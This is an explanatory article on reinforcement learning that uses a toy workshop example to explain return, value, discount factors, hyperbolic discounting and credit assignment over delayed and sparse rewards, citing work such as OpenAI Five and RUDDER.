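# How delayed and sparse rewards teach reinforcement learners to plan and invest

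## Reward, return and value: what a reinforcement learner is trained to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The program tries something and receives a number (very often zero), and a training algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour that brought more reward becomes more common. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind, instead uses examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon and Go, controllers for robots and simulated gliders, and language models that work through a problem over many steps.

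In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), Sutton and Barto identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that distinguish the field. An action affects the next situation and, through it, every later reward, so a choice early in a game can decide the result a hundred moves later. Some trained agents pass up a small reward now for a larger one later without being told to. Whether training produces this behavior depends on a few quantities, which are easy to compute in a toy example.

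### The workshop

In a simple example, a workshop is open for 20 steps. At each step the agent, the program that acts, either gathers or builds. Gathering gives a reward of 1 and building gives 0. Once the agent has built five times, gathering gives 3 for the remaining steps.

An agent that gathers at every step collects 20. An agent that builds for the first five steps and gathers for the other 15 collects 3 × 15 = 45. Stopping short of the fifth build is worse than never starting:

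| Builds at the start, then only gathering | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 6 | 42 |

In the usual vocabulary, gathering and building are the *actions*. The *reward* is the number the training process gives the learner at each step. An *episode* is one run of the workshop, from opening to closing. Everything resets afterwards, and rewards from the next run do not count towards this one.

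The *state* is the information about the situation on which the agent bases its choice. Sutton and Barto require it to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, a condition known as the Markov property. Here the state consists of the number of builds so far and the number of steps left. The number of steps left matters because it can change which plan earns more. With eight steps left and nothing built, five builds followed by three gathers earn 9, while eight gathers earn 8. With seven steps left, five builds and two gathers earn 6, while seven gathers earn 7.

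The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each action available in each state. The policy can be a table in a small task, but in most modern systems it is a neural network, and training consists of changing the network's parameters, the many adjustable numbers inside it. According to the *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021), the policy is all the agent needs to control its behaviour once learning has ended. An engineer could switch off the reward after training and the agent would go on acting as before. The training algorithm works to increase reward, but experiments are needed to find out what the trained agent acts to bring about, even when textbooks describe maximising reward as its goal.

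### Return and value

Training does not try to raise the reward at any single step. It tries to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a step onward. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $T$ is the end of the episode, then

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T.$$

Many algorithms shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The workshop totals above use γ = 1, which means no shrinking at all. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, allows that choice when the length of the episode is known in advance. With or without discounting, the return has a property on which a great deal of the theory rests, namely that each return contains the next one:

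$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

A return is a fact about one episode, and the learner knows it only once the episode is over. To choose well in the middle of things it needs a forecast. The *value* of a state under a policy π is the return to expect from that state if the agent follows π from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. Putting the recursion for the return into this definition gives the Bellman equation:

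$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,].$$

A state's value is the next reward plus the (discounted) value of the next state. The agent that builds five times and then gathers starts in a state with value 45. Each build gives no reward and leaves the value at 45. Each gather then gives a reward of 3 and lowers the value by 3, through 42 and 39 down to 0 at the end. Reward alone is a poor guide to action here because all the building happens in states with high value and no reward. Sutton and Barto make the general point that good choices lead to states of highest value, whatever the reward on the way.

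Value depends on the policy as well as the state. Suppose the agent has built four times and has 16 steps left. The state is worth 16 if the agent's policy is to gather until the end, but 45 if its policy is to build once more and then gather. So if a learner's policy never completes the fifth build, its values can be perfectly accurate and still not show that the fourth build was useful.

The environment supplies rewards directly, but value is not directly observed (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the learner has to estimate it from experience. This estimate, which can be wrong, is what people usually mean by "the value function" of a trained system.

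### How learning changes behaviour

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent runs an episode with a policy that leaves some room for chance, so that in the workshop it gathers at some steps and builds at others. The algorithm then looks at the return that followed each action and shifts the parameters to make actions with high returns more likely. In REINFORCE, the classic version, which Ronald Williams introduced, the update for each step is

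$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta),$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is a small step size, and the gradient term is the direction in which to move θ so as to raise the probability of the action $A_t$ that the agent took. In the workshop no return is ever negative, so under this rule nearly every action gets some push upwards and only the differences in push matter. Programmers therefore usually subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the state's value. Actions with a better return than usual then become more likely, and actions with a worse one become less likely. An episode that happens to include five early builds and ends with a total of 42 strengthens those builds, though each of them paid nothing. It also strengthens the pointless sixth build that kept the total from reaching 45. Only an average over many episodes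 separates the useful actions from the ones that came along for the ride, and Murphy lists slow convergence from such noisy estimates as the main weakness of the approach.

Temporal-difference methods, which Sutton formalised in 1988, work on the value estimates. After every step they move the estimate for the state just left towards the next reward plus the estimate for the state just reached:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,].$$

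Temporal-difference learning uses the Bellman equation with an estimate in place of the true value on the right-hand side. Sutton and Barto explain it with a commuter who keeps predicting the time left until home. The "reward" here is minutes on the road, and the task is only to predict them. Leaving the highway, the commuter expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the car is stuck behind a truck, with perhaps 10 minutes still to go. The new estimate of the time from the highway exit is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, so with a step size of one half, the learner immediately raises the old estimate from 15 to 17.5. A Monte Carlo method waits until the car reaches home, 23 minutes after the exit, and then raises the estimate to 19. The temporal-difference learner makes its correction sooner, but relies on a second estimate that may also be wrong. Proofs show that the estimates still converge to the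 true values for a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, under suitable conditions on the step size.

Better forecasts alone do not change what an agent does. In Q-learning, the method behind many of the game-playing agents, the agent estimates a value for each action in each state, which is the return to expect after taking that action. It then mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Actor–critic methods combine both families. They train the policy (the actor) by policy gradient, using a value function (the critic) to judge whether things went better or worse than expected.

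Neither policy gradients nor temporal differences require any knowledge of how the workshop operates. An older survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), makes a distinction that is still used: a model-free method learns a controller without learning a model, while a model-based method learns a model and derives the controller from it. A model here is anything that predicts what the environment will do, such as which state and reward will follow a given action. With a model in which the fifth build raises the reward for gathering to 3, a program can calculate 15 × 3 before it takes its first action. A model-free learner may store the value 45 for "build" without representing why it has that value. It will typically also need many more episodes to learn the value, because it can find out what a sequence of actions leads to only by trying it or by combining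 parts of past experience.

The label describes what the programmers built. A large network trained without an explicit model might still learn to work out consequences internally. Finding out whether it does requires examining the trained network or carefully testing its behaviour.

### Late rewards and rare rewards

Delayed and sparse rewards overlap and are often confused, but they cause different problems. A *delayed* reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. Backgammon is an example if the program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the final move. Every game, however badly played, ends with a reward that carries some information, but the program has to work out which of the many earlier moves were responsible for it. This is the credit assignment problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore call the biggest one facing a reinforcement learner.

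A *sparse* reward is zero at nearly every step. For example, a learner might guess the code to a lock with 10,000 possible codes, trying one code per step and receiving a reward of 1 as soon as it guesses correctly. Because the reward is immediate, it is clear which action earned it. But a learner that guesses at random will succeed on average once in 10,000 steps, and until its first success it has nothing to learn from, because every wrong code gives the same reward of zero.

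The word "sparse" covers two situations. Many authors call backgammon's reward sparse because it is zero at nearly all *steps*. The lock is a harsher case if each guess is its own episode, because the reward is then zero in nearly all *episodes*. A maze that gives +1 for escape and 0 otherwise can be sparse in both senses, since the reward comes at the end of a long walk and most early walks may never reach the exit. Sutton and Barto describe agents in such tasks as liable to wander aimlessly for long periods, and trace the observation to Marvin Minsky, who called it the "plateau problem" in 1961. Language-model agents often train on an *outcome-only* reward, a single number at the end for success or failure. How sparse that reward is depends on how often the model already succeeds.

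The workshop has two versions that isolate the effect of delay. In the prompt version, the agent receives a reward of 1 or 3 on each step it gathers. In the late version, each reward goes into a running total that the agent receives at the last step, so it sees nineteen zeros and then, say, a 20 or a 45. The state in the late version has to include the running total, because the final reward depends on it. Without discounting, a given sequence of 20 actions earns the same total in both versions, so the best policy is also the same. Halfway through the build-first plan, the agent has 30 still to receive in the prompt version and 45 in the late version. The difference of 15 is reward already earned, which no later action can change, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

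Even the version with prompt rewards involves some delay. It rewards gathering promptly, but the benefit of building comes only later, as higher rewards for other actions. The version with late rewards adds a second delay to the one inherent in building. Neither version is sparse in the harsher sense, because an agent receives no reward only if it never gathers.

In both versions, the learner is rewarded for gathering but not for building. A designer could add a bonus for each build, but Sutton and Barto advise against this kind of reward because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Without a bonus, the learner's first step in the prompt version earns 1 for gathering or 0 for building. If it builds once and goes back to gathering, it finishes with 19, one less than if it had never built, and a second, third and fourth build each lower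 the total further. This leaves open why the learner would build five times.

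## Discounting: how a learner weighs reward now against reward later

Training can favour the five builds only if they raise the return, and that depends on how much a late reward counts towards it. The discount factor γ sets this weight. Written out in full, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

When the discount factor γ is 0, the learner counts only the next reward. When γ is between 0 and 1, each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is called exponential (or geometric) discounting.

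An agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This number is the *discount horizon*, which is roughly how many steps of future reward count. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less the further away they are. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, point out that at γ = 0.99, a common setting for simulated robots, a reward of 1 a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004. Their tasks last up to 2,000 steps.

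| γ | Discount horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 5 steps later | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.17 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The horizon is a number of steps, so its length in minutes depends on how often the agent acts. To take the next ten minutes into account, a program that acts several times a second needs a γ much closer to 1 than one that acts once a minute.

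Discounting can also represent risk. Suppose delay itself doesn't reduce a reward's value, but each step has a 1-in-100 chance of ending the episode. A reward $k$ steps away then arrives with probability 0.99ᵏ, so its expected value is the same as that of a certain reward discounted at γ = 0.99.

### When building pays

Take a workshop that never closes and pays for each gather at once. Gathering forever returns 1/(1 − γ). Building first brings five zeros and then 3 per step, which returns 3γ⁵/(1 − γ). Building wins if

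$$3\gamma^5 > 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma > (1/3)^{1/5} \approx 0.80.$$

At that value the discount horizon is about five steps, roughly the length of the building phase. More generally, an investment that takes $n$ steps without reward and multiplies all later reward by $m$ is worthwhile if $m\gamma^n > 1$. At γ = 0.99, tripling later reward is worth up to 109 steps without reward.

The calculation changes once the agent has done some of the building, because only the remaining builds count. At γ = 0.7, an agent that has completed no builds or one build does better to gather. After two builds, three remain, and 3 × 0.7³ is 1.03, so finishing is just worthwhile.

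With a closing time and no discounting, gathering for the $N$ steps left earns $N$, while building first earns $3(N - 5)$. Building earns more when $N$ is greater than 7.5, which is why the minimum is eight steps. In the 20-step workshop with discounting, the break-even γ is about 0.81, slightly higher than in the endless workshop, because the agent has less time to collect the higher reward.

In the endless workshop, raising γ beyond the break-even value does not change the best policy. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every decision problem with finitely many states and actions and no end has such a critical value, above which the best discounted policy also earns the highest average reward per step. *Delayed Geometric Discounts* (Jarboui and Akakzia, 2022) notes that this value can be arbitrarily close to 1, where the computations become unstable. Its example is a U-shaped maze with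 a reward of 1 in one arm and 0.9 in the other. At γ = 0.99, the best policy from some starting points heads for the 0.9. If the larger reward is eleven steps farther away, it is worth only 0.99¹¹, or 0.895, relative to the smaller one's 0.9.

All this assumes that the learner receives the reward for each gather at once. At γ = 0.7, gathering in the 20-step workshop then has a return of 3.33, against 1.67 for building first. If the whole total instead arrives at the last step, building becomes the better plan. Both totals are then multiplied by γ¹⁹, because the reward comes 19 steps after the first possible one. At γ = 0.7, the return from the start is 0.7¹⁹ × 20 ≈ 0.023 for gathering and 0.7¹⁹ × 45 ≈ 0.051 for building. Building has the higher return at every γ above zero.

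A low γ therefore counts against an investment only if the payoff comes later than the reward the agent gives up for it, so delay alone does not make an agent impatient. Building first can still be the better choice at a low γ if the workshop pays before closing time. If it paid every eight steps, building first would bring 9 at the first payment and gathering 8, and building would stay ahead at every later payment. If it paid every seven steps, the first payment would be 6 for building and 7 for gathering, and a low enough γ would favour gathering again.

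The late version is harder to learn from, though. At γ = 0.7 the two plans differ by only 0.03, which noise in the learner's estimates can easily hide.

### Why engineers discount rewards they want in full

In most tasks the designer cares about the undiscounted total, such as all the points in a game, but programmers usually discount anyway. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) therefore distinguishes two discount factors. The *evaluation* discount factor is part of the task and is used to measure how well a policy did. The *guidance* discount factor, a term from Nan Jiang and colleagues, is used by the learning algorithm and is often lower.

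A lower guidance factor makes training more stable, mainly because it gives less weight to the distant rewards that make long returns so variable. Li and colleagues tested this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor–critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In two of their three tasks, a simulated robot had to visit 15 zones, and in one of these each zone had its own deadline. In the third, it had to turn six zones the same colour. The robot received rewards for partial progress, so sparse reward was not the difficulty. PPO did better on all three tasks when it trained with some discounting, even though Li and colleagues scored the agents by undiscounted return.

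Whether a learner can do without discounting depends partly on the algorithm. Li and colleagues modified PPO so that it estimated the spread of possible returns as well as their average, and made more cautious updates where the spread was wide. Without discounting, this version roughly matched or beat ordinary PPO with discounting, though it generally needed more experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) used agents to adjust the population size of a running genetic algorithm, a search method that mutates and recombines candidate solutions. Episodes differed greatly in length, and a conventional γ consistently made results worse. Setting γ to 1 solved this for an agent based on Q-learning, but variance was again a problem for PPO.

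Discounting also helps when data are scarce. Amit and colleagues show why with a few lines of algebra. The error in the temporal-difference rule is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. If γ is the guidance factor and $\gamma_e$ the higher evaluation factor, this error is equal to

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)\right].$$

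The first three terms in the bracket are an ordinary update at the higher factor, with the reward scaled up a little. The last term pulls $V(s)$ towards zero. With $\gamma_e$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the pull is a tenth of the current estimate. Lowering γ therefore has the same effect as adding a penalty on large value estimates, which statisticians call *regularisation*. It makes the estimates somewhat wrong on average, but less sensitive to chance variation in a small sample. This helps because each state's value estimate depends on the next state's, so a chance error in a late state spreads back to earlier ones, multiplied by γ at each step.

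Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 small, randomly generated grid worlds with an evaluation factor of 0.99. When the learner had few trajectories, a lower guidance factor brought its value estimates much closer to the true ones. They also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 was best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps. Results differed widely between robots, and an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's parameters sometimes worked as well or better. Discounting also helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. This is partly because, in the formula, the pull towards zero acts only when the learner visits a state, so it is weakest for the states with the least data.

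Jiang and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in 2015, which Amit and colleagues summarise. A program that plans with a model learned from little data may do better with a low γ, because calculations that run many steps ahead in an inaccurate model are of little use.

In the workshop this remedy would backfire. A γ of 0.7 might steady the learner's estimates, but with prompt payment it would also make gathering the better plan. The robots of Li and colleagues show the same kind of harm in a harder task. On one map with deadlines, two zones were about to expire at the start. Agents trained without discounting went to those two first. Agents trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of them soon failed. The average scores on this task, over 100 maps and five training runs, depend on the measure:

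| Agent | Return discounted at 0.99 | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained at γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| Modified PPO, trained at γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Two-level agent, upper level trained at γ = 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

The two-level agent has an upper policy that picks the next zone and a lower policy that steers towards it. Of the three agents, PPO at γ = 0.99 scored best on the measure it was trained on and worst on the one the designers cared about. Discounting does not explain every shortfall, since the two-level agent beat PPO on both measures in the colour task.

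### Longer horizons in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, faced much longer delays. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes around 20,000 decisions. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) convert the discount horizon into game time by multiplying it by the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and continued its training with several different horizons. The longer the horizon, the more often the resulting agent beat the original. Win rates kept improving up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller.

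At the start of a 45-minute game, the reward for winning has a weight of about 0.0000003 if the horizon is 180 seconds, and about 0.04 if it is 840 seconds. With the shorter horizon, the final victory had practically no direct influence on how the agent learned to open the game. Smaller rewards, such as those for killing opponents and collecting resources, shaped its opening instead. The OpenAI team had added these by hand and considered them important for successful training.

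Berner and colleagues conclude from the experiment that their method could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn to maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes away. The win rates support the more modest claim that an already skilled agent improved when later rewards counted for more. Because the agent received so many rewards along the way, it could have improved without connecting any single move to an event twelve minutes later.

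Lengthening the horizon helped only up to a point. In the main training run, the engineers raised it in stages from 60 to 840 seconds. A second run, started from scratch with the final version of the software, went only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet the agent it produced won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues therefore judged the increase from 360 to 840 seconds unimportant. Starting low and going up still fits the analysis by Amit and colleagues, since a learner with more data needs the penalty from a low γ less. They trace the idea of raising γ during training to a 1997 paper.

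### Discounting and speed in language-model agents

Discounting can make the better plan look worse in the workshop, but in a task with a single reward for success, sooner or later, it encourages the agent to be quick. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a guessing game in *GEM*, a collection of practice environments for language-model agents. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess the model learns whether the number is larger or smaller, so the best strategy is to halve the remaining range every time. The lower they set γ, the fewer turns the trained model took, approaching the optimum they give of about 5.6 turns (the base-2 logarithm of 50).

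Suppose for simplicity that a correct guess gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start of the game is 0.59 if the learner succeeds on the sixth turn and 0.31 if it succeeds on the twelfth. With γ = 1, the return is 1 in both cases, so the reward does not train the learner to favour the faster search.

The effect of γ also depends on what the programmers treat as a single action. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If every token is an action, an episode has thousands of steps, and γ = 0.99 would shrink a reward at the end to almost nothing. According to Liu and colleagues, successful systems of this type tend to combine an outcome-only reward with γ = 1. In the guessing game, they treated each complete response as one action, so γ applied once per turn. A third option is to treat the whole interaction as a single action. Many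 projects do this to use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method that compares several attempts at the same task. With only one action there is no delay to discount, so γ is in effect fixed at 1.

Engineers who use GRPO can still get quick agents by adjusting the maximum number of turns. Unlike discounting, a limit of twelve turns gives a success on the fifth turn the same reward as one on the twelfth, and gives no reward for a success that would take thirteen. The agent can therefore spend turns on preparation without losing reward, as long as it still succeeds within the limit, and training will favour those turns if they raise the chance of success.

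### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of preference

With exponential discounting, preferences do not change merely because time passes. An agent with γ = 0.7, choosing between a reward of 1 now and 3 after five steps, values the later reward at 3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.50, so it takes the 1. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth about 0.028 and 0.014. The agent still prefers the smaller, earlier reward because the extra delay multiplies both values by 0.7¹⁰.

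Psychologists often find a different pattern in people and animals, called *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward $d$ steps away has the weight 1/(1 + $kd$), where $k$ sets how steeply the weight falls. The weight drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. With $k$ = 1, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 in five steps values them at 1 and 3/6 = 0.5, so it takes the 1. If both rewards are ten steps further away, their values are 1/11 = 0.09 and 3/16 = 0.19, and the agent prefers to wait for the 3. Its preference switches as the smaller reward gets close, between two steps before that reward (0.33 against 0.38) and one step before it (0.50 against 0.43).

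Under hyperbolic discounting, the relative weights of the same future rewards change as time passes. An agent might therefore plan to start building later, but gather instead when the time comes. The changing weights also mean that no single factor connects today's return with tomorrow's, as the Bellman equation requires.

Jarboui and Akakzia encountered a more general form of this problem. They combined several discount factors into weightings, some of which give the most weight to rewards a certain distance in the future rather than to immediate ones. Such a weighting suits an agent that should give up early gains. But the best policy under it generally changes over time, so the best action in a given state can depend on when the agent reaches it. When they restricted the agent to one unchanging policy, they lost the usual guarantee that each round of policy improvement makes the policy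 better, and the algorithm could cycle among poor policies. They also developed an algorithm that computes a separate policy for each of the first steps, then switches to ordinary discounting.

### Several discount rates at once

Hyperbolic weights can be assembled from exponential ones. The average of γᵈ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^d \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+d},$$

which is the hyperbolic weight for $k$ = 1. If γ stands for the chance that an episode continues after each step, the formula also suggests a reason for hyperbolic discounting. An agent that knows this chance should discount exponentially. An agent that considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely would arrive at hyperbolic weights by averaging.

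In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), William Fedus and colleagues trained a network to estimate values for many discount factors at the same time. Each set of estimates has its own Bellman equation, so the network can learn them with ordinary temporal-difference learning. A weighted sum of the estimates approximates the hyperbolic value. They also found that learning over several horizons often improved a strong agent for Atari video games, even without hyperbolic discounting.

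A learner that estimates value at two discount factors can tell a small reward soon from a large one later, even when one of the estimates is the same for both. At γ = 0.7, a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 3 in five steps both have a value of about 0.5. At γ = 0.9, their values are 0.5 and about 1.77.

Animal brains may do something similar. The firing of dopamine neurons resembles the error term in temporal-difference learning, rising when things turn out better than expected. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset, Tano and colleagues report that individual dopamine neurons in mice behave as if they had different discount factors. A neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in another, which suggests that it is a stable property of the cell.

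### The γ of training and the time preference of the trained agent

The discount factor, γ, is a setting of the training algorithm. An ordinary policy network does not receive it as an input, and engineers can discard it along with the reward after training. Any patience the trained agent shows comes from its learned parameters. The training γ is a reasonable first guess at that patience, and the robots that rushed to the nearest zone behaved much as one would expect with a γ of 0.99.

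The guess can easily be wrong. In the 20-step workshop, an agent trained at γ = 0.7 with late rewards and an agent trained at γ = 0.99 with prompt rewards can both learn to build five times and then gather, so an observer could not tell from this behavior which one trained with the lower γ. An agent that only gathers may have trained with a low γ, or it may never have reached the fifth build during training and so never found the higher reward.

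An experimenter could separate these two explanations by starting the gathering agent partway through the task. Suppose the agent trained at γ = 0.7 with prompt rewards, and the experimenter then places it in workshops with zero to four builds done and plenty of time left. If it has learned what the fifth build does, it should gather when zero or one build is done and build when two, three or four are done, as calculated above. If it has never encountered the higher reward, it has no reason to build in any of these workshops.

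To measure an agent's time preference in general, an experimenter gives it a series of choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, lengthening the delay until the agent picks each about equally often. An agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.99 per step should be indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after about 109 steps, and should stay indifferent when both rewards are delayed further by the same amount. If its choices reverse, its discounting is not exponential. The choices should also be new to the agent, because in familiar ones it may just repeat what was rewarded in training. This is hard to arrange because the agent has to know what each option offers, and teaching it this through further training could change the preference being measured.

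Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) report in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the agent was trained with a γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, which corresponds to a horizon of 14 minutes. They trained small additional networks to predict coming events from the agent's internal state, and found information there about its next targets 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The agent may look further ahead than this, because the additional networks had their own decay factor, with a horizon of about two minutes, which made distant events hard to detect. Information about the next target also doesn't show how the agent would trade an early gain against a later one. A more direct test would give it a choice between destroying one tower now and two towers five minutes later.

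## Delay: how credit for a late reward reaches an early action

Discounting determines how much a late reward counts, but training also needs some way to decide which earlier actions earned the reward before it can make them more common. This is the credit assignment problem, which Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) still found the mathematical nature of credit poorly defined. Informally, the difficulty is telling lucky outcomes from those caused by good decisions.

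Most algorithms use the *advantage* of an action, which is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. Like value, advantage depends on the agent's policy. For a workshop agent that otherwise only gathers, building at the first step has an advantage of 19 − 20 = −1. For an agent that builds until it has five builds and then gathers, building at the first step has an advantage of 0, and gathering at that step has an advantage of 43 − 45 = −2.

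A learner can estimate these numbers by passing value back from state to state or by using the returns of whole episodes.

### One state at a time, or all at once

In the late version of the workshop, the learner receives all its reward at the last step. It keeps a table with one value estimate per state, all starting at zero. In this simplified example, it plays the same 20 actions in every episode, earns 45 each time and does not discount.

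In the first episode, the one-step temporal-difference rule changes only the estimate for the state before the last action, because the other nineteen corrections compare zero with zero. In the second episode, the estimate for the state before that one changes too, because the next state's estimate is no longer zero. The first state's estimate does not change until the twentieth episode. With a step size of one half, it then rises from 0 to 45 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 0.00004. It reaches 25 after 40 episodes and comes close to 45 after about 60. Programs that store old episodes and replay them need fewer new ones, but each update still carries value back by only one state.

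Until the late reward's value has propagated back to the early actions, the estimates for those actions are wrong in a predictable direction, which statisticians call *bias*. This bias comes from *bootstrapping*, which means correcting one estimate using another.

A learner that waits until the end and uses the whole return avoids this problem. After one episode, it moves the first state's estimate halfway to 45. But the return has high *variance* because it depends on everything that happened after the action, most of which the action did not influence. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at every step to decide between building and gathering. Building at the first step then raises the average total from about 19.5 to about 20.5, because it brings the fifth build forward. But the totals have a standard deviation of about 5, so the learner needs roughly 200 episodes starting with each action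 before a difference of 1 is twice as large as its standard error. In a longer episode with more rewards, the standard deviation grows, while the effect of the first build may stay the same.

### Eligibility traces

*Eligibility traces* are a compromise between the two routes. The learner marks each state it visits, and the marker fades by a factor of γλ at each step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When something turns out better or worse than expected, the learner corrects its estimates for all marked states at once, in proportion to what is left of each marker. The method is one-step temporal-difference learning when λ = 0, because only the latest state has a marker, and essentially the whole-return method when λ = 1. In the late workshop with γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the first state receives 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, of the final correction in the first episode.

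After $k$ steps a marker has shrunk to (γλ)ᵏ. For a delay of 100 steps this gives:

| γ | λ | Share of the correction that arrives directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.00001 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.006 |

At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away should count for 0.37 of its value. With λ = 0.95, a common setting for the closely related calculation in PPO, only 0.002 of its value reaches the action directly. The rest has to come through the value estimates of the states in between, which may contain errors. Raising λ increases the direct share but brings the noise back. Traces therefore help a good deal over delays of ten or twenty steps and much less over hundreds.

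### Methods built for long delays

Around 2019 several groups looked for ways to send credit straight to the action responsible, however far back it lay.

RUDDER, by Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the final return from the episode so far. In its simplest form, the algorithm then rewards the learner at each step with the change in that prediction. Suppose an agent in the late workshop has built four times at the start. In half of the past episodes that began this way, it built a fifth time and then gathered, for a total of 45. In the other half it only gathered, for a total of 16. The network should therefore predict 30.5. If the agent now builds, the prediction rises to 45 and the learner immediately receives 14.5. If it gathers, the prediction falls to 16 and the learner receives −14.5. Apart from a constant, the new rewards over an episode add up to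 the original total, so the best plan doesn't change. The learner gets this early credit for building only if the second network predicts well, which it can learn to do only from episodes that include the fifth build.

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues designed tasks in which noise is the main obstacle (*Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, 2019). Most have three phases. In the first, the agent can do something useful but receives no reward. In the second, it spends 30 seconds, or 450 steps, collecting apples for points. In the third, it can earn a further reward, but it can do so reliably only if it did the right thing in the first phase. In one task, the agent must look for a coloured square in a two-room maze and, after collecting apples, pick the matching colour out of four.

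The apples make the early search hard to learn. Hung and colleagues show that, without discounting, large variance in the apple reward obscures the learning signal for the first phase, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls in inverse proportion to that variance. In their main setting, each apple was worth five points and the total apple reward had a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. Discounting removes this noise but also the final reward. At γ = 0.96, one of the values they tried, a reward 450 steps away keeps about a hundred-millionth of its weight.

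Their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, makes use of the agent's memory. The agent stores a compressed record of every step. At each later step it retrieves the records that help it to predict value and choose an action. Sometimes it comes across the coloured square by accident, and because choosing a colour brings a reward almost immediately, ordinary short-term learning is enough to teach it to retrieve that moment when it faces the four colours. The algorithm treats a strong retrieval as a link between the later moment $t_3$ and the earlier moment $t_1$. It then adds the later value estimate to the learning target for the earlier step:

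$$\tilde R_{t_1} = r_{t_1} + \gamma \hat V_{t_1+1} + c\,\hat V_{t_3}.$$

The first two terms are the usual one-step target. The third acts as an extra reward for having looked at the square, scaled down by a constant factor $c$ (0.9 in one of the experiments). Since the sum skips the second phase, it leaves out the apple rewards. The algorithm ignores weak retrievals. It also ignores retrievals of events less than one discount horizon ago, because ordinary learning can handle those events.

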